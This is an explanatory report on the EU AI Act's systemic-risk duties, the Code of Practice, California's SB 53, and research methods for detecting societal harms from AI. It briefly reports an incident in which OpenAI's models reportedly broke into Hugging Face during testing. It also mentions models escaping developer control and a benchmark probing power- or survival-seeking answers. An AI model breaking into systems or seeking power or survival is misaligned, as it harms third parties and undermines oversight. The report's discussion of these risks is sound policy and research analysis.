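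Two weeks later, the politicians who had led the negotiations on the AI Act, including members of the European Parliament from several parties, protested to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. They said they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary. Civil society groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society, then sent their own letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, in which they answered three arguments for the shorter list.

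One of the drafters' arguments was that companies could comply more easily if the Code resembled the safety frameworks they already used. The groups replied that those frameworks were inadequate, since all but one failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The drafters' argument has some practical merit, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main providers refuse to sign. That is a reason to keep the requirements modest, but it does not show that the risks left out of the Code are small.

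Another argument was that discrimination mostly arises in finished products, so the companies that build them should deal with it. This holds for the instruction to prefer recent graduates, but is much weaker when the bias comes from the model's training, which the software company can't inspect. The groups also pointed out that the Act gives providers duties even where other companies have their own.

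The third argument was legal, and it produced two incompatible readings of the Act. On the narrow reading, providers must assess only risks that result from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The drafters defended this reading in a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They called the link to those capabilities the core of the definition of systemic risk and said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, criticised the draft for requiring that risks result from these capabilities.

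On the broad reading, which the negotiators supported, capabilities matter only when the Commission decides which models to cover. Once a model is covered, its provider must assess every risk the model poses to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. This would clearly include age bias in the hiring model.

The broad reading has good support in Recital 110, which mentions harmful bias and disinformation, and in Article 51, which allows the Commission to designate a model because of its impact. Its weakness is that Article 55 requires providers to assess "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) defines as risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If that phrase only helped to select models, it would serve no purpose in the definition. Recital 110 can help a court interpret the definition but can't override it.

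The middle meaning that Hacker and colleagues describe probably fits the text best, since it gives the phrase some effect without excluding whole subjects. Under this reading, the treatment of age bias would depend on evidence about particular models. The Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over the interpretation.

The final text kept the four specified risks and did not add discrimination back to them. But signatories must now consider all five types of risk when they compile their own list, so they can no longer rule out risks to rights or democracy without considering them. They can still conclude that none of those risks is systemic. Hacker and colleagues call this a "fundamental rights gap" and expect both providers and regulators to keep focusing on the four specified risks.

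### What providers publish

Most of the leading Western providers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta said it would not sign. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety work follows the Code (Daws, 2026, in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

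The frameworks that companies had published by early 2025 mostly dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act or improve themselves without enough human control. The civil society letter noted that Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

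Companies may still test for risks that their frameworks leave out. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results on social bias in the reports that accompany their models, and in October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release. A framework usually commits the company to specific safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of danger, whereas the company can choose whether to act on a bad bias score in a model report.

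These frameworks leave out discrimination partly because they grew out of worries about dangerous abilities. It is fairly natural to require stronger protection once a model can help a novice make a weapon, but there is no similar point at which a model becomes able to discriminate. However, the Code lets providers define tiers by a model's tendencies, such as the size of an age gap, so this difficulty is not a sufficient reason to leave discrimination out.

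Even when a risk is on the compulsory list, providers may not assess it well. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers test for biological risks with different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare. Biological weapons are among the risks providers have studied most, so assessments of harm to democracy or equality would probably vary even more.

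### The first months of enforcement

The duties in Article 55 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, testing models itself and ordering a provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

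The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how providers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

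The emphasis on security is understandable because the requests followed a summer of security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. The subjects Virkkunen described did not include discrimination or elections. Answers to the question about monitoring could still reveal such harms if providers look for them. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and then risks a fine.

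*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A recall would be a blunt remedy for the hiring model, since it would also take the model away from hospitals, schools and all its other users. An order to publish the age gap or retrain the model would be more proportionate, but the AI Office would first have to establish that the bias is a systemic risk.

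The AI Office may also lack the staff to argue such cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The public can help a little through the channels the office has opened for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

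Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers make judgements about what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to present these as choices. In her view, more staff would not solve this problem. She proposes a public classification of such decisions, which would leave providers free to choose but make their choices visible. For the hiring model, it could distinguish a provider that had tested for age bias and found little from one that had never tested for it, when both might otherwise report that they had found no systemic risk.

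### A narrower law in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It also uses a training compute threshold, set at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Developers that train models above this threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes its developer's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out with little human oversight. Age bias in hiring can't qualify, however many people it affects. The state deals with it through employment law, and its rules on automated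 hiring decisions took effect in October 2025.

This avoids the argument about what "specific" means, and developers can tell fairly easily which risks they have to assess. The drawback is that employment regulators usually examine one employer or one product at a time.

US state laws may also apply to models earlier than the EU's rules do. The EU's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the market, so it is unclear how far they apply to a model that a company only tests or uses internally. Zhang Ying, in a September 2026 commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, notes that California counts later rounds of training towards its threshold and that a new Illinois law explicitly covers development. The difference hardly matters for the hiring model, which can't reject anyone until an employer starts using it.

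## How researchers detect harm to a whole society

The Code of Practice lets a provider decide which risks beyond the four specified ones are systemic, but for many harms the provider has little evidence on which to base that decision. Testing a model takes days or weeks, while finding out whether it has weakened trust in elections or closed a profession to beginners may take years. Researchers also can't compare a country that uses AI with the same country without it.

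### Model, user and society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and what changes in society. For false information, testers would first check how often the model gets facts wrong. Experiments would then test whether users believe the errors, and population surveys would measure whether trust in the news has changed.

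A result at one level of testing, good or bad, may not carry over to the next. The medical chatbots that usually named a relevant condition in written cases were much less successful when people used them. Conversely, a model can produce false content that is unlikely to fool anyone, such as Weidinger and colleagues' example of a video of a cat scuba diving.

Inferring effects on society from effects on users is just as uncertain. If researchers give an AI writing tool to 500 of a city's 10,000 job seekers, those 500 may get 20% more interviews. If all 10,000 get the tool and employers hold the same number of interviews as before, the average gain is zero. Economists call this an equilibrium effect, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that it can make small trials misleading.

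Most of the evaluations identified by October 2023 tested only the model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) later examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release. Developers reported little about social impacts, and less over time about bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias more thoroughly, but only developers know where the models' training data came from. The review left out effects on society as a whole because they depend on how people use a model.

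### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Other researchers can reproduce the score and compare it across models. However, no users take part in the test, and it may not measure what it is supposed to measure. One test of harmful stereotypes counted innocent word pairs such as "Norwegian" and "salmon" as stereotypes.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for *Measuring what Matters* and found recurring weaknesses in tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions drawn from the benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Without these, a reader can't tell whether the difference between 82 and 78 correct answers out of 100 is due to chance.

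### A grade for systemic risk

In September 2026, the research group EuroSafeAI released the Systemic Risk Index, which converts benchmark results into grades for the public. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks into the Code's four specified risks and tested 18 models.

Models may have seen the original items in training, so answers to the original wording don't count towards the grade. Instead, each model gets versions with new wording, a different tone or a different framing, and one that asks it to reconsider its answer. It also gets the request inside an invented work setting, with documents and a conversation history. Fixed rules score the multiple-choice answers, and two AI models judge the rest.

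Users of the index can then average all the scores or count only the worst score on each item. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B look about equally safe on the average, at 73.7 and 72.4, but they score 53.3 and 35.8 on the worst-case measure. The average is a better guide to how a model handles typical requests, while the worst-case score is a better guide to how it handles someone who keeps rewording a harmful request.

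Users can also decide how much a model's general ability should count against it:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on a separate capability index, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. A model with *s* = 80 and *c* = 64 scores 80 if *w* is 0, about 54 if *w* is 0.5, and 36 if *w* is 1. The score includes capability because a model that helps with harm is more dangerous if it is more capable. No test can determine the right weight, so this index lets users see how much the grade depends on it. The final score falls into one of 15 bands from F− to A+.

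The index has the same gaps as the Code's list, so a hiring model that disadvantages older applicants could still get an A. It also doesn't cover lost jobs or dependence on one provider.

Coverage is uneven within the categories too. The grade for loss of control comes from a single benchmark, which asks models to choose between answers about wanting power or survival. The manipulation items test, for example, whether a model agrees to act as an unethical persuader, but not whether it would change anyone's mind. A human checker also thought that only half of a sample of 16 manipulation items still tested the same harm after a change of wording or tone.

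Emmerson and colleagues say that the index does not fully measure systemic risk or compliance with the law. Readers may miss this, since 20 of the 21 people who tried the index said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

Zhijing Jin, one of the index's creators, also worked on the paper in which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call for evaluations that measure effects on institutions. The index can't measure those effects because the benchmarks it draws on test one model at a time.

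### Simulated users

Auditors can also invent users and record how a system treats them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) takes its user profiles from survey data. An AI agent behaves identically for two versions of a profile that differ in one attribute, such as age. Audits of hiring models similarly change only the name on a CV. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) uses invented conversations to look for persuasion the user didn't ask for.

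These audits are inexpensive and put nobody at risk. They can show that a system treats two kinds of user differently, but not how many such users exist or what those users do next. Simulated users also tend to be too cooperative. Tests in which AI models played patients did not reveal the trouble that real people had with medical chatbots.

### How many people a trial needs

Random assignment gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but effects that matter to a society can be too small for most trials to detect. A common rule gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

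*n* ≈ 16σ²/δ²

δ is the smallest change worth detecting. The variance, σ², measures how much individual outcomes differ. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "yes" outcomes.

The 16 follows from two conventions. Researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. To meet both, δ must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the groups, which is √(2σ²/*n*). Solving for *n* gives (2 × 2.8²)σ²/δ², or about 16σ²/δ².

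When a candidate has about 50% of the vote, the variance of the vote (σ²) is 0.25. Detecting a one-point change then takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 40,000 people per group, and detecting a half-point change takes 160,000. The rough estimate was that chatbots might cause 0.24% of voters to switch in an election. Detecting that would take about 1.4 million people across both groups, 18 times as many as took part in the largest persuasion experiment.

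A trial needs far fewer people if researchers ask participants before it starts how they plan to vote. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, the earlier answers explain 81% of the variance in the later ones. That leaves 19% unexplained, and 7,600 people per group are then enough to detect a one-point change.

A larger sample doesn't help if the harm reaches both groups in a trial. If AI-written references make selection committees distrust every letter, students whose referees don't use AI suffer as well, and the trial shows no difference. Researchers could assign whole towns to each group instead, but neighbours resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people studied in each town and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 people per town and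 a correlation of just 0.02, a requirement of 40,000 people per group rises to about 119,000, or nearly 1,200 towns per group.

### Records of real conversations

Usage data shows what people do with AI outside experiments. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) describes three ways researchers can get this data: users donate it, companies publish reports, or companies share it directly. By 2026, researchers had tried all three.

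For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under EU data protection law and donate them. The histories contained 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions for how to continue rose from about 11% to almost 50%, a change that data from a single point in time would not have shown.

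Donated data can also show differences in use that companies' categories obscure. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They point out that OpenAI's category "practical guidance" groups questions about symptoms with questions about religious practice.

However, the donors in both studies came from websites that offer paid tasks, and Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) adds that donors could leave conversations out. Someone who has confided in a chatbot about suicide may well leave out those conversations.

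Providers have far more data, which helps them detect rare events. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. At the rates it found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Because this is fewer than one in a thousand, a tester who read 500 conversations would probably find none. The figure is an estimate of how many conversations could cause harm, not how many people were harmed.

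Outsiders can't easily check what companies report. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the researcher Anka Reuel says in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which has combined seven existing datasets into 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 users. Anthropic's filter for work-related use would remove 48% of these conversations, including a disproportionate share of the personal and sensitive ones, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026).

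Outside researchers have begun to get access to company usage data on a small scale. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received only categories and percentages. They could publish results that embarrassed Anthropic, but the company could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

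The teams never saw a conversation, so they could hardly tell when a badly worded question had put conversations in the wrong category. They tested their questions on a public dataset first, but its conversations were more casual than Claude's, and some questions that had worked on the dataset gave misleading results on Claude's conversations. The privacy reviews also made the pilot slow and expensive.

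The pilot covered only consumer accounts, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, so it excluded traffic from products that companies build on Claude. A recruitment program or a benefits office would normally use a model through such a product, and many of the shared errors described in this report would occur in that traffic.

Researchers also have limited access to the models. In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT. The offer doesn't include the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the training data, which researchers who study AI have asked for (Axios, *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to the weights helps prevent misuse.

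### Incident reports and official statistics

Incident databases collect cases in which AI has reportedly caused harm, often from the news. They are good for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. But they can't show how often AI causes harm, because nobody knows how many uses went well. If reports double in a year, the reason may be more harm, more users, or more interest from journalists. The databases also miss harms that nobody notices, such as a wrong dose given at a thousand clinics.

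Population statistics can include both the clinics' patients and people who have never used AI. Hospital records, payroll data and surveys show how illness, jobs or trust change across a country, but they usually can't show why. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that evidence gathered after the harm comes too late to prevent it.

### The society nobody observes

To know what AI changed, researchers would have to compare a society with the same society without AI. They can't observe that second society, called the counterfactual, so they have to base every estimate on something they can observe instead.

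If trust in elections fell from 60% to 55% in a country where chatbots spread quickly, and from 58% to 56% in a neighbouring country where they spread slowly, researchers might attribute the extra 3-point fall to the difference in chatbot use. This assumes that trust would otherwise have fallen equally in both countries. A corruption scandal in the first country could account for all 3 points. AI-made rumours could also cross the border and lower trust in both countries, in which case the 3-point estimate would be too low.

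Sudden changes in access allow better comparisons. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023, and economists compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere. The Italians' output fell for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that bypass such blocks. The comparison shows how people cope when they briefly lose a tool, but very little about how years of using it affect a profession.

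### Societies of AI agents

Researchers who lack a second society for comparison can simulate one. They have many AI agents act as people, then change one condition and run the simulation again. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend using such simulations to test institutions before a harm occurs. The results are useful only if the agents behave enough like people.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM agents with human players from an earlier experiment. The researchers placed 625 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. In every round, each agent chose to cooperate or defect. It earned 7 points from a neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if it defected against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise.

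Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off among both humans and agents. People cooperated 36.8% of the time on average and the agents 29.1%. However, some of this agreement comes from the researchers' choice of model, because they tried nine and used the one that came closest to the human data. Individual cooperation rates also varied much less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 7 points compared with 17 for humans. The agents also reacted differently from people to what their neighbours had just done.

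The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that differences among individuals can determine how a whole group behaves. Suppose each of 100 people breaks a norm only after a certain number of others have. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, the first person breaks the norm unprompted, the second follows, and so on until all 100 have broken it. If everyone's threshold is 50, nobody breaks it, although the average threshold is almost the same. A simulation whose agents are too similar could therefore miss the collapse of a norm.

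Trivial details can also change the results. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 open-weight models through five classic experiments. Swapping the order in which two actions appeared lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. He concludes that such simulations currently support "exploratory claims and no more". His models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and larger ones may do better. For now, researchers might use a simulated planning office to suggest which part of a consultation would fail first, but not to estimate how many letters would make it fail.

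### Asking experts

Expert surveys can cover harms that haven't happened yet. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures against four risks, including discrimination and harm to democracy. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would help.

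The survey records what experts believe, and they may all overlook the same things. The results also depend on the assumption that the law would require each measure and that companies would carry it out well. Fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry, where people might have doubted that assumption.

### Early warning

An early warning has to come from something that changes before the harm is widespread. The failures Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe, and the evidence on jobs and healthcare, suggest several possible warning signs.

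| Indicator | What a rise could mean | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models giving the same wrong answer | More shared-model error | Anyone who can query the models |
| Submissions per official | A consultation that nobody can read properly | Public bodies |
| Agencies relying on a single provider | Greater damage from an outage | Procurement offices |
| Users asking a chatbot whom to vote for | More political influence | Providers |
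| Interval cancers under one software version | A faulty update | Hospitals and cancer registries |
| The gap in hiring between young and experienced workers | Fewer jobs for beginners | Payroll companies and statistics offices |

The first three measure exposure, so they can rise before anyone is hurt. The last two measure harm that has already begun, though researchers could still use them to detect it years before anyone would otherwise notice.

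Detecting some harms requires data from two organisations. For example, a hospital knows which women developed cancer but may not know that its supplier changed the AI model in March, and the supplier does not know about the cancers. Unless one of them shares its records, neither can link the change to the cancers.

### Will a broad search always find something?

Anyone who watches enough indicators will find an alarming one, even if AI has changed nothing. With 100 independent indicators, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers should expect five false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 99.4%. A researcher who picks out those five afterwards can give a convincing explanation of how AI caused each one.

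Researchers can best guard against false alarms by choosing the indicators, the comparison group and the alarm threshold before looking at the data. This practice, called pre-registration, has become routine in the experimental social sciences, as Bin Tareaf notes. Researchers also need a stricter standard for each indicator. Allowing a 0.05% risk of a false alarm on each of 100 indicators keeps the total risk at about 5%, but it raises the sample needed to detect a one-point change from 40,000 people per group to about 95,000.

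A fixed list of harms can't include one that nobody has imagined, and providers can train their models to do well on a published test. Researchers therefore still need to search without a list, but they can do so in one country's data and then check their findings against another's.

Small studies can miss a real change. Two polls of 1,000 people each, taken a year apart, can reliably detect only a change in trust of about six percentage points or more. If trust fell by three points, the pollster would probably report no significant change.
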